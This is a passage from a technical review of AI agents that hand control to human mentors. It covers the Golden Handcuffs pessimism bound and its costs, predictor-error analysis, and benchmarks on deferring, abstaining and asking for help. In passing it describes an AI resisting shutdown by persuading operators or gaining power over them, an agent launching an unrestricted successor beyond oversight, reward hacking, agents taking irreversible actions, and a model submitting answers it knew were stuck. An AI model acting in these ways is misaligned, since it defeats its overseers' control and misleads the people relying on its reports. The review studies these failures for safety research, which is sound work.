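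This is only an upper bound, and probably a very loose one. If the agent knew the true environment from the start, so that $w_\mu = 1$, the terms with $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ would be zero, but the formula would still give about $2\times10^{26}$ steps. Nearly all of these come from the term for the future beyond each rollout. An agent that already knows the environment doesn't need rollouts to predict that future, so it would not incur the loss this term allows for.

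The factor $(L+1)^2$ appears because the proof allows for errors in value as large as the full range from $-L$ to 1. In the true environment, values lie between 0 and 1, so the agent might catch up with its mentor far sooner than the theorem guarantees, but the theorem does not show how much sooner.

The algorithm directly sets the share of steps spent in rollouts, so a better proof would not reduce the mentor's 70% share near step $10^6$. To reduce it, the designers would have to change the schedule, which would also change the balance between learning and interruption in the bound.

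### Assumptions

The theorem assumes that the environment is realizable. Unlike the guarantees for Mentee and Cohen and Hutter's agent, it does not assume this of the mentor's policy, because the Golden Handcuffs agent does not model its mentors. The agent checks the value of its own best plan and learns from what happens when a mentor acts. A human mentor can therefore follow a policy that nobody could describe in advance.

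The performance theorem also doesn't require competent mentors, though a bad mentor sets a low standard. However, like Mentee, the agent does not treat a mentor's choices as evidence about the environment.

The limit on safety deferrals and the performance theorem also require that the agent never receives a negative reward. Designers can usually ensure this by limiting the reward signal to between 0 and 1. But if a fault produced a reward of −1,000 even once, the agent would give more weight to environments with such rewards. Neither result would then apply, and the agent might defer for a very long time.

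The condition also requires a reward at every step forever, because Ebtekar and Cohen treat a missing reward like a negative one. If someone might switch the agent off for good, the designers have to represent this as a state that keeps giving rewards of 0 or more.

Finally, a mentor must always be available. Liaw and Plaut note that one may not be, so their agent abstains instead of asking. This requirement is hard to meet here because rollouts start at random, without notice, and last for hundreds of steps. A self-driving car might hand over control halfway through overtaking a lorry. If the human couldn't complete the manoeuvre and crashed, the measured shortfall would barely change, because the agent is compared with a mentor who takes over at that same moment.

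## Golden Handcuffs: the safety bound and what it costs in performance

The Golden Handcuffs agent hands control to a mentor when even its best plan has an expected value of −1 or lower. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if $L$ is large enough, this check prevents the agent from being the first to cause any event with a simple enough description. However, the required $L$ is enormous, and a larger $L$ weakens the performance guarantee and keeps the mentor in control for longer.

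### Moments that a short program can pick out

Ebtekar and Cohen use stopping complexity to define what counts as new. The stopping complexity of a moment in the agent's history is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning, one bit at a time, and halts at that moment without reading any further.

Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, compare this to telling a driver which exit to take on a long road. Giving the exit's number takes a longer message the further away the exit is. "The first exit after the first bridge" stays short however far away the bridge is. "The last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver would have to see the bridge before knowing which exit was meant.

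Similarly, "halt when the car first drives onto a pavement" can pick out one moment in years of driving. To pick out a moment on an uneventful stretch of motorway, a program may have to count steps instead, and specifying a typical step among the first billion takes about 30 bits.

Moments with low stopping complexity are rare. Each program halts at most once on a given history, and there are fewer than $2^n$ programs shorter than $n$ bits. So fewer than 1,024 moments can have a stopping complexity below 10, however long the car drives.

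The idea comes from *Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016), which represents a law of nature by the sequences of observations it forbids. The law fails when the history first matches one of these sequences. A moment with low stopping complexity is one when a simple law fails for the first time. When the law "this car never drives on pavements" fails, for example, the car's records are little help in predicting what happens next.

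The safety theorem uses a closely related quantity, the stopping probability. This is the probability that a program written by tossing coins halts at exactly this moment:

$$M_{\text{stop}}(x) = \sum_{p\text{ halts at the end of }x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $x$ is the history so far and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$. A single 20-bit program that halts there contributes about one in a million. Over a whole history, the stopping probabilities add up to less than 1, because a random program can halt only once.

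### Why the agent hands over

For the safety theorem, the agent's mixture $\xi$ has to be the universal prior. It is as if someone tossed coins to write a program, and that program then produced the agent's observations and rewards. Some of these programs have three parts:

- a fixed instruction $i$, which tells the computer how to combine the other two parts;
- a world program, which produces observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions;
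- a watcher, which reads the history and may halt at some point.

Until the watcher halts, the agent receives whatever the world program produces. After that, every reward is $-L$ forever.

The proof finds the probability that the agent must give to such a world turning bad now:

1. A random program begins with the instruction $i$ with probability $2^{-|i|}$.
2. The world program is itself random, so it produces the history so far with the same probability as $\xi$ does.
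3. The watcher halts at exactly this moment with probability $M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t})$.

Multiplying these gives the joint probability of the history so far and a reward of $-L$ from now on. To get the agent's current belief, we divide by the probability that $\xi$ gives to the history, which cancels the factor from step 2. The agent therefore gives a probability of at least $2^{-|i|}M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t})$ to receiving $-L$ at every step from now on. More experience cannot lower the belief below this bound, because these worlds have predicted the past as well as the agent's mixture has.

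All other rewards are at most 1, so the value of the agent's best plan satisfies

$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) \le 1-(L+1)\,2^{-|i|}M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}).$$

With $L = 1{,}000$, for example, a 1% chance of receiving $-L$ forever limits the value to $0.99 - 10 = -9.01$, far below the threshold. In general, the agent must hand over if

$$M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}) \ge \frac{2^{|i|+1}}{L+1}.$$

The same calculation applies after the agent has chosen an action but before it sees the result. If the action creates a moment that is novel enough, its value is −1 or lower. The agent acts for itself only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses such an action and instead does something more familiar or hands over to the human.

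The performance theorem assumes that the agent's list includes the true environment and that real rewards are never negative. The safety proof needs neither assumption. It requires only that rewards stay between $-L$ and 1 and that the prior is universal, since a universal prior gives every finite history a positive probability.

The condition is hard to meet at moderate values of $L$. Since $M_{\text{stop}}$ is always below 1, the theorem can apply at $L = 1{,}000$ only if the instruction $i$ is at most 8 bits long.

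### Which events the agent never causes first

Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that can decide, for any history ending in an action, whether that action has just brought about event $E$. A slightly longer program can run this test after every action and halt the first time the answer is yes. The moment at which $E$ first happens therefore has a stopping complexity of at most $K(E)$ plus a constant. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that if

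$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent never triggers $E$ by its own choice until a mentor has done so. If no mentor ever causes a certain catastrophe, the agent's own actions never cause it either. The designers do not have to define the catastrophe, but they do need an upper limit on $K(E)$.

A larger $L$ also protects against repeats of $E$. To halt at the $n$th occurrence of $E$, a program has to specify $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2(n+1)$ bits. Multiplying $L$ by $n(\log_2(n+1))^2$ therefore keeps the agent from causing any of the first $n$ occurrences. This factor is about 5 for two occurrences and 120 for ten. If $L$ is large enough, a mentor who once drives onto a pavement by accident does not free the agent to do the same.

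Like the 2020 theorem, the corollary covers only events that an action completes. A crash may show up only in the next observation, in which case the agent hands over control just after the crash. Ebtekar and Cohen see this as a way to contain reward hacking, where an agent earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend. If this leads to a recognizable catastrophe, a mentor immediately takes over and can shut the agent down.

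As with the 2020 agent, $E$ can be "an action that no mentor would ever take" if a short program can recognize such actions. This helps little when the mentor is a human driver, because describing the driver's policy would probably take a very long program.

### The unknown constant

The constant $C$ includes the length of the instruction $i$ and the extra bits needed to turn a test for $E$ into a program that halts. It depends on the reference computer used to measure program length, but not on the event, the history or $L$. Ebtekar and Cohen do not estimate $C$.

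Theorists often ignore such constants because changing the reference computer shifts Kolmogorov complexity by only a limited amount. Leike and Hutter (2015) know of no similar result for the AIXI agent, and their paper *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that an unlucky choice of computer can make the agent misbehave drastically. The constant matters for the Golden Handcuffs agent because it appears in an exponent. A $C$ of 50 multiplies the required $L$ by about $10^{15}$, and a $C$ of 100 multiplies it by about $10^{30}$.

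The length of $E$'s description matters just as much. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text. A program that recognizes a pavement in camera images would probably be far longer. If it were 10,000 bits long, $L$ would need to exceed $10^{3{,}010}$ even with $C = 0$.

### What each extra bit costs

One more bit in the description of $E$ doubles the required $L$. Ebtekar and Cohen do not calculate what this does to their performance bound, but the arithmetic is short. For long runs, their bound on the average squared shortfall against the best mentor is roughly

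$$\left(\frac{4}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}+6\right)\frac{L^2}{T^{1/3}}.$$

If $L$ doubles, $T^{1/3}$ has to grow fourfold to keep the bound at the same level, which means $T$ has to grow 64-fold. The number of steps before the bound becomes informative therefore grows roughly as $L^6$, and ten more bits multiply that number by about $10^{18}$.

If $K(E)+C$ is 150, $L$ is about $1.4\times10^{45}$. With one mentor and a true environment of prior weight $2^{-100}$, the bound is then uninformative for the first $10^{278}$ steps. Correcting the learning term makes this period slightly longer.

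A better performance proof might reduce these figures, but the safety result also implies a loss of performance that no such proof could remove. The corollary applies even to the trivial event "the agent or a mentor has just acted", which happens for the $n$th time at step $n$, so a large $L$ keeps the agent from acting at all during the early steps.

Suppose the designers choose the smallest $L$ that the corollary allows for protection against $E$. Let $b$ be the number of bits by which $E$'s description exceeds that of the trivial event. The agent cannot act for itself at step $n$ until

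$$n\,(\log_2(n+1))^2 > 2^b.$$

Before then, a mentor chooses every action. The unknown constant cancels, so we can calculate how long this lasts for a car that makes ten decisions per second:

| Extra bits $b$ | Steps with only mentors in control | Driving time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,500 | 11 minutes |
| 30 | 2.4 million | 2.8 days |
| 40 | 1.2 billion | 3.8 years |
| 100 | $1.7\times10^{26}$ | $5\times10^{17}$ years |

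Each extra bit nearly doubles the wait because early steps are easy to identify by number. They therefore all count as novel, however ordinary the driving. Even later, the car may have to hand control to the mentor at a step with an unusually simple number, such as the trillionth. The agent need not lose reward during these handovers if the mentor drives well, but it saves the mentor no work.

Designers could reduce $C$ by choosing a reference computer on which the instruction $i$ is very short. For example, a one-bit code for $i$ would lengthen other programs by only one bit. A smaller $C$ would lower the required $L$ and make the performance bound informative sooner. The mentor-only period would remain, because it does not depend on $C$.

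Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that a larger $L$ makes the agent more conservative, and say that experiments are needed to find out whether any setting suits real tasks. An $L$ much smaller than the corollary requires might avoid many dangers in practice. They add that theory is still needed to identify how the agent could fail and to predict whether good experimental results would hold in new situations.

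### What improved since 2020

The pessimism Cohen and Hutter's agent needs for its safety guarantee depends on both the event and the prior weight of the true environment. The Golden Handcuffs bound does not depend on the environment's complexity, because the probability of the history cancels in the proof.

The new guarantee also holds with certainty, not just with high probability. With bad luck, the 2020 agent's set could lose the model that makes the agent avoid an event, but the Golden Handcuffs agent keeps every model in its average.

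The improvement in the numbers is smaller if mentors control the first part of the run, as Cohen and Hutter suggested. Their requirement then depends mainly on the event, as the Golden Handcuffs requirement does. With enough pessimism, their agent also defers at steps whose numbers are simple, because its set of possible worlds includes some where all reward ends at such a step.

Ebtekar and Cohen get a simpler bound, but their agent is not computable. Cohen and Hutter could restrict their list to models with a limited running time. The universal prior covers every event that any program can decide, but no computer can calculate the agent's expected value exactly, or even decide in every case whether it is −1 or lower.

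Ebtekar and Cohen reply that the restricted models from 2020 could also be used here, although the resulting algorithm would still be very slow. They also point to evidence that neural networks succeed partly because they approximate universal prediction. If so, existing training methods might be adapted to build an approximate version of the algorithm. They note that Xu and colleagues trained neural networks to be pessimistic in 2025, though for a different purpose.

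A large $L$ makes approximation harder. At $L = 1.4\times10^{45}$, the agent defers to the human when the probability of receiving $-L$ forever reaches roughly $10^{-45}$, so a learned predictor would have to estimate such tiny probabilities correctly. Suwandi derives a bound on the error in the agent's expected value, which grows in proportion to $L+1$.

### Harmless firsts and unrestricted successors

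The agent treats good and bad surprises alike. Suppose the mentor's fastest journey on a route took 31 minutes. "Faster than any journey so far" is a short description, so with a large enough $L$ the agent will hand control to the mentor right after the first journey under 31 minutes. If the agent is certain that its next action will beat that time, and $\gamma = 0.99$, that action is worth at most $0.01 - 0.99 = -0.98$, so the agent would choose almost any familiar route instead.

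More generally, Ebtekar and Cohen say that the agent cannot achieve a superhuman outcome if it is a simple event beyond its mentors' abilities. This is consistent with the performance theorem, which compares the agent only with its mentors. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe. Verifying this may be difficult because each mentor takes over in situations that the agent or other mentors have created. For example, a driver who would never approach a bend too fast may still crash after taking control of a car that is already doing so.

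The last problem raised in Golden Handcuffs is what the agent might build. Golden Handcuffs compares its design with an AI that has an off switch but plans as if nobody will press it. Such an AI has no direct reason to guard the switch. However, it may learn that its operators expect the switch to work and will scrap any AI whose switch fails, so it "plays dead" when they press it. Pressing the switch then lowers its reward, which gives it a reason to persuade its operators not to press it or to gain power over them.

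The Golden Handcuffs agent also plans as if it will never hand over control. Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be more robust because the trigger is internal. When the agent's own expected value falls too low, a mentor can take over and redirect it or shut it down. But by then the agent might already have created a successor without this safeguard. The mentor would not gain control of the successor by taking over the original, and might have no way to stop it.

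Ebtekar and Cohen leave the problem of an agent launching an unrestricted successor to future work. The safety corollary would help if a short program could recognize such a launch from the agent's history, and if no mentor had ever launched an unrestricted successor. If the mentors write and run software every day, the short program would have to distinguish a dangerous successor from the ordinary programs they start.

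## When the agent's predictions are only approximate

The Golden Handcuffs agent checks whether the expected value of its best plan is −1 or less, but no computer can calculate that value exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen leave computable approximations to future work. A working agent would probably predict with a trained neural network, and the network's errors could keep it from deferring when the ideal agent would have.

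In an October 2026 preprint, Suwandi works out how accurate such a predictor must be. Under the elementary bound, errors of up to $e$ reduce performance by at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$, but this bound requires a limit on the error in every situation the agent reaches. Suwandi instead starts from the predictor's average error during training.

### Training error and coverage

Suppose the predictor learns from runs of a fixed length in which some training policy chose the actions. Before each observation, the predictor assigns a probability to every possible outcome. If it assigned probability $p$ to the actual outcome, the penalty is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The training error $\eta$ is the predictor's expected total penalty over a run, minus the expected total for the ideal Bayesian mixture. For example, if the mixture gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads and the predictor gives it 50.1%, this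 one prediction adds about 2.9 millionths of a bit to $\eta$.

A small $\eta$ guarantees little about situations that were rare in training. Suppose the drivers in the training runs took a mountain pass on one journey in ten, and the agent now takes it every time. The predictor's errors about the pass affect ten times as many journeys as they did in training. This factor, the coverage ratio, is the probability that the agent's policy reaches a situation divided by the probability that the training policy did. If the drivers never took the pass, the ratio is infinite and $\eta$ places no limit on the errors there.

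To bound the error in a policy's value, Suwandi chooses a number $c$ and calls a branch poorly covered if its coverage ratio exceeds $c$. Let $\delta$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ enters such a branch at some point in a run. If $\rho$ is the learned predictor and values lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\left|V^\pi_\xi - V^\pi_\rho\right| \le \delta + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}.$$

The proof uses an imaginary third predictor, which copies the ideal mixture until the run enters a poorly covered branch and the learned predictor from then on. It differs from the mixture only on runs that enter such a branch, which gives the first term. It differs from the learned predictor only in well-covered situations, where each error counts at most $c$ times as much as in training. This second difference therefore totals at most $c\eta$ bits, which a standard inequality converts into the square-root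 term.

Both terms are necessary. If the predictor makes no errors in training but is wrong about an action that never appeared in training, the value error can equal the probability of taking that action.

The coverage ratio applies to whole histories, so it can grow very quickly. In an example adapted from Suwandi, the training policy turned left or right at random at each of 20 junctions. Turning left at every junction succeeds 25% of the time, but the predictor expects 75%. Every other route succeeds half the time. Only about one training run in a million took the all-left route, so the mistake adds only 0.76 millionths of a bit to $\eta$. The agent still picks this route, because it has the highest predicted success rate. With $c$ equal to the coverage ratio of about a million, the bound on the value error is 0.52, and the actual error is 0.5.

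### Raising the threshold

In Golden Handcuffs, values range from $-L$ to 1, so every value error is $L+1$ times as large. Let $b$ be the largest error that the bound allows, on the scale from 0 to 1, for any policy the agent considers. Suwandi proves that the learned agent never misses an ideal deferral if it defers whenever the estimated value of its best plan is at most

$$-1 + (L+1)\,b.$$

The estimate can exceed the ideal value by at most $(L+1)b$. So if the ideal value is −1 or lower, the estimate cannot be above the raised threshold. A planner that fails to find the learned model's best plan only lowers the estimate, which makes the agent defer more.

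The table below gives the raised threshold for $L = 1{,}000$, a coverage ratio of at most 10 and no uncovered branches. These illustrative figures are calculated from the formula and do not appear in Suwandi's paper.

| Training error $\eta$ (bits) | Value error $b$ | Raised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.00019 | −0.81 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.00059 | −0.41 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.0019 | 0.86 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.019 | 17.6 |

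The highest possible value is 1, so an agent with an error of $10^{-4}$ bits always defers. So does any agent with an error above about $1.15\times10^{-6}$ bits. This threshold is smaller than the error from misjudging the probability of heads on one fair coin flip by a tenth of a percentage point.

The requirement is so strict because the original check depends on detecting very small probabilities, such as the 0.2% risk of permanent disaster that triggers a deferral at $L = 1{,}000$. With a training error of $10^{-6}$ bits, the predictor may be wrong about a probability by up to 0.19 percentage points, which is almost as large as that risk. At $L = 1.4\times10^{45}$, the value in the earlier safety example, the agent always defers unless the training error is below about $6\times10^{-91}$ bits.

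Avoiding missed deferrals is also not enough to make the agent useful. The learned estimate may be too low by $(L+1)b$ as well as too high, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent acts unless the ideal value is above $-1+2(L+1)b$. At a training error of $10^{-6}$ bits, this threshold is 2.73, which the ideal value cannot reach. For the theorem to guarantee that the agent acts when the ideal value is 0.9, the training error would have to be below $2.6\times10^{-7}$ bits.

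Uncovered branches also raise the threshold, by about 1 for each 0.1% chance of entering one, so a 0.2% chance is enough to make the agent always defer. The number $b$ must hold for every plan the agent considers, so if even one plan begins with an action that training never included, $b$ is 1 and the threshold is 1,000.

Designers could prevent this by letting the agent consider only well-covered plans. Removing plans cannot raise the value of the best one, so an ideal agent with the same restriction would still defer whenever the unrestricted ideal agent would. The learned agent would therefore also defer in all those cases. However, it could do little that the training policy had not already done fairly often.

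### Rare situations

So far, the threshold applies to one decision at the start of a run. Later in the run, the agent needs accurate predictions given everything that has happened. Suwandi shows that if training reached a history with probability $p$, the error from that point on can be as large as $\eta/p$. For a history that occurs in one training run in a thousand, an overall error of $10^{-9}$ bits guarantees only that the later error is at most $10^{-6}$ bits, which brings the threshold back to 0.86. The theorem gives no guarantee for histories that training never reached.

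This is a serious problem for Golden Handcuffs because its safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. Situations that are new to the agent will often be rare in its training data too, so the predictor may be least reliable when the deferral check matters most.

An unusual environment causes the same difficulty, because the training error is an average over all environments, weighted by the prior. Once the agent's observations have ruled out every environment except one with prior weight $w$, the probability that training reached the agent's current history is at most $w$. If $w$ is $2^{-100}$, guaranteeing an error of $10^{-6}$ bits at that point requires a training error below about $8\times10^{-37}$ bits.

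Suwandi proves that a universal prior contains infinitely many environments in which the prediction error can grow in proportion to both $1/w$ and the coverage ratio. The penalty for a rare environment disappears if the agent cannot yet distinguish it from the others. The proof also uses predictors constructed to be wrong in the worst places, and it does not show that ordinary training would produce them.

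Other results limit how small $\eta$ can be. If a predictor with limited memory no longer stores the result of a fair coin toss and later has to predict an exact repeat of it, it loses one bit. This is a million times the error that gave a threshold of 0.86. Suwandi also shows that no single computable predictor can keep its total error, relative to a mixture that includes every computable sequence, bounded in runs of every length. The error grows at least in proportion to the length of the run, though the rate may be tiny. No fixed limit on total error can therefore cover an agent that runs forever, as the Golden Handcuffs agent does.

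### The same deferrals, a different outcome

Even an agent that defers at exactly the right moments can act badly when it isn't deferring. Suwandi gives a one-step example, recast here in terms of driving. Two roads lead out of a town, and one is blocked. The agent considers each road equally likely to be blocked. It receives a reward of 1 for choosing the open road and 0 for the blocked one, so either choice has an expected reward of 0.5. The ideal agent breaks the tie by turning left. The learned predictor's estimate for turning right is 0.501, so the learned agent turns right.

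The deferral threshold in this example is 0, so neither agent defers. If the right-hand road is blocked, the ideal agent gets through, but the learned agent is certain to fail. If the training runs took each road equally often, the training error is only 1.4 millionths of a bit. Reducing this error further does not help, because even the slightest preference for the right-hand road makes the learned agent take it.

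The ideal agent succeeds here by luck and would have failed if the left-hand road had been blocked, so Suwandi does not present the example as a failure of Golden Handcuffs. The example shows that an agent can match the ideal agent's deferrals and still not avoid the same events. Suwandi leaves open what further conditions would be enough to ensure that it does.

The raised threshold may protect Golden Handcuffs better than this example suggests. The ideal Golden Handcuffs agent avoids a simple new event because any action that causes it has an expected value of −1 or lower. The failing action in the example is worth 0.5, so no such check would have stopped it. If the learned agent acts only on plans whose estimated value is above the raised threshold, the ideal value of each plan must be above −1, so its first action cannot be one that the safety theorem rules out. Suwandi does not make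 this argument, which would first require extending the results from finite runs to an agent that runs forever. The argument also helps only where $b$ is small. If training never included the action, the agent has to defer.

### Learning when to yield control

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how accurately trained systems judge when to hand over. They test simpler agents and don't measure $\eta$ or coverage ratios. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) studied a novice that has mastered its training tasks and then faces different ones, such as a larger maze or a harder level of a video game. At each step, a coordination policy lets either the novice or an expert choose the action. The novice trains without the expert, so it cannot learn from experience when it helps to hand over.

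Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The experts were programs. Each step under the expert's control incurred a penalty, and the final score combined results for several penalty sizes. With the largest penalty, an agent that always deferred would get about zero reward.

Most of the methods defer when a single number crosses a threshold. Some measure the novice's confidence by how strongly it prefers one action over the others. Others use a neural network trained to recognize situations unlike those in the training data. The simplest method ignores the situation and defers at random with a fixed probability.

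Danesh and colleagues chose the threshold or probability without access to the expert by simulating the handover. They trained a weaker novice on fewer tasks and had the original novice act as the expert. This worked well, and choosing with perfect knowledge of the test results did little better in most environments.

No method came first in more than three environments, and random deferral beat more sophisticated methods in several. With so many methods, each might win only a few environments even if all of them worked well, so it is more informative to compare them with a coordination policy trained directly on the test tasks, with the expert present. That policy did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. A real agent in this setting could not be trained this way, but the result shows that better handover decisions were possible. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold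 on one number is too simple a rule.

The detector of unfamiliar situations did significantly worse than the confidence measures in 10 environments. Plaut and colleagues' guarantees assume that the agent can measure distances between situations perfectly. The experiment tested only one type of detector, but it suggests that designers cannot rely on that assumption.

### Language models that defer to a stronger model

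*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hands individual steps from a small language model to a larger one. The small model proposes an action, and the system uses that model's own probabilities to calculate how improbable the action's word fragments are on average. If this average exceeds a threshold, the large model chooses the action instead. Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold on 100 practice episodes, aiming for five handovers per episode.

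The test used 400 household tasks in a text-based simulator, with at most 50 steps per task. The small model, Qwen3-80B, completed 68.3% of the tasks alone, and the large model, GPT-5.2, completed 78.3% alone. Together they completed 80.8%, with the large model choosing about 15% of the actions.

However, handing over at random moments also raised the success rate to 77.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the large model at all, and the remaining 3.8 percentage points are not much larger than the statistical uncertainty. In a grid world, the combination succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 93% for random handovers and 99% for GPT-5.2 alone.

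The uncertainty score only weakly predicts mistakes. Piatrashyn and colleagues had another language model label 2,411 of the small model's steps as right or wrong. A randomly chosen step labeled wrong had a higher score than a randomly chosen step labeled right 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In the household tasks, the system also tended to hand over late. The small model became less certain as it went further wrong, so the large model often took over after a series of bad decisions. A late handover is acceptable if the large model can still recover, but in an environment with traps, recovery may no longer be possible.

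Handing over also changed the situations that the small model faced afterwards. Piatrashyn and colleagues had set the threshold using runs without handovers, so the number of handovers in the test differed slightly from the target, a small example of the coverage problem.

### Knowing when to stop

A language-model agent can also stop instead of deferring to a human. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the option to quit in 144 scenarios with simulated tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The user's request was harmless but left out something important. One version of the instructions used an informal version of pessimism, requiring the model to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences for any of its possible next actions, or if it lacked the information to act safely.

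Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. With these instructions, safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Just mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by 0.17. Results varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no change in helpfulness. GPT-4o quit 58% and its helpfulness fell by 0.31, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit.

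Every scenario was designed to be risky, so these results cannot show whether the models would also quit safe tasks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. The two tasks differ in a single detail, such as a missing parameter or a tool that fails. An agent passes only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average.

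Liu and colleagues tested 17 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 passed fewer than half. Models that were better at solving tasks were not consistently better at stopping when they should. Some agents detected the problem only after taking an irreversible action. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook might cancel it and only then find that no suitable flight was available. A deferral rule that the agent applies before every action can prevent this only if the agent also predicts the action's consequences.

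### Asking for missing information

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask for help partway through a task. They removed or obscured several pieces of essential information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Many of the gaps became apparent only once the agent had started work. The agent could use a tool to question a language model, which played the human and supplied a missing piece if the question was specific enough.

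The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask. It also gives the share of gaps that the model's questions resolved.

| Model | Database tasks, all information | Had to ask | Gaps resolved | Programming tasks, all information | Had to ask | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
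| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

The success rates are low partly because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. If a task has four gaps and the agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each, it resolves all four only 14% of the time.

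The GPT models usually acted on a wrong assumption without detecting that it was wrong, while Claude Opus 4.6 more often detected a problem but did not act on it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classified as alignment failures, Claude stated in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. A better estimate of uncertainty would not be enough for such a model, because it does not act on the problems it already detects.

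Training can improve how well a model asks for missing information. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, on 120 tasks. It received a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps in the information that it found. On 30 new tasks of the same kind, the model found more of the gaps, asked fewer useless questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. However, the model learned to ask for facts while keeping control of the task, and answering questions is easier for the human than taking over halfway through. The reward also depended on a complete list of the gaps, which the designers had because they had created them.

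## What the guarantees have in common and what they assume about the human

The table compares the six agents that defer to a human and have a proof about the reward they collect. The "distance agent" is the one Plaut and colleagues designed. "From the present" means the comparator takes over from the agent's current history, and "from the start" means it has its own run from the first step.

| Agent | Defers when | Comparator | Rate | Assumed of the mentor | Assumed of the environment |
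|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary rule | Taking the action once is worth less than letting the mentor act | Mentor, from any state | No loss with exact values; at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$ with errors up to $e$ | The agent knows the mentor's values | The state contains everything relevant to the future |
| Kosoy's agent (2019) | Under some remaining hypothesis, the advisor would never take the action | Best policy, from the start | $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally, is on the agent's list | Finitely many states, known rewards, is on the agent's finite list |
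| Mentee | At random, more often the more it expects to learn | Mentor, from the present | Limit only | Has positive prior weight | Has positive prior weight; the agent's horizon stays bounded |
| Pessimistic agent | The mentor's sampled value beats its own best worst case by a random margin, or that worst case is 0 | Mentor, from the present | Limit only | Has positive prior weight | Has positive prior weight; rewards stay above a fixed positive number |
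| Distance agent | No nearby case on record has the mentor taking the same action; also at random | Mentor, from the start | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms | Follows a policy from a known, simple class; its actions carry over to nearby states | Fully observed; states not too concentrated, or a stricter limit on the policy class |
| Golden Handcuffs | Its best plan has an expected value of −1 or lower; also at random | Best mentor, from the present | $T^{2/3}\ln T$ for the sum of squared shortfalls | Is always available | Has positive prior weight; rewards never negative |

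The rates are in different units. Kosoy's regret is a share of the largest possible discounted reward. Measured in reward, it grows like the planning horizon to the power 3/4. The distance agent's regret has an exponent of 3/4 if one number describes the state and 21/22 if ten numbers do. For Golden Handcuffs, the sum of the shortfalls has an exponent of 5/6. Halving the average loss takes a run 16 times as long with an exponent of 3/4 and 64 times as long with 5/6.

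The agents also differ in how much help they need. If the horizon grows 16-fold, Kosoy's bound on the number of requests doubles, the number of steps Golden Handcuffs spends in scheduled rollouts grows somewhat more than sixfold, and the distance agent's bound grows eightfold even with one-dimensional states. For Mentee and the pessimistic agent, the theorems show only that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

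### A limited amount to learn

Most of these proofs use the same argument. The agent has a limited amount to learn, and each deferral made in real doubt reduces what is left. Once it has enough evidence about the mentor, it acts alone. The limit on what there is to learn is the logarithm of the number of hypotheses for Kosoy's agent and the entropy of the prior for Mentee. The distance agent's limit is geometric, because a bounded space can hold only so many situations that are far apart.

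The agents differ in when they act without asking the human. Suppose a car reaches a flooded road where the water is 30 cm deep, and its mentor has driven through water 10 cm deep. Kosoy's agent drives through only if, under every hypothesis it still holds, the mentor might do so at this depth. The distance agent looks for a recorded case of similar depth in which the mentor drove through. Mentee is more likely to ask if it cannot predict what the mentor would do or what would happen next. But once it has learned that the mentor always turns back, asking would teach it nothing more, and it may drive through if it expects a good outcome on average.

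The safety check in Golden Handcuffs ignores the mentor, so the agent relies on its scheduled rollouts for evidence about what the mentor can achieve.

This evidence is useful only if the mentor keeps behaving in the way that produced it. Kosoy's advisor and the distance agent's mentor each follow a fixed policy that depends only on the current state. With the other learning agents, the mentor's policy can depend on the whole history, so the mentor's behavior may change over time, but the policy itself is still fixed.

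### From the present or from the start

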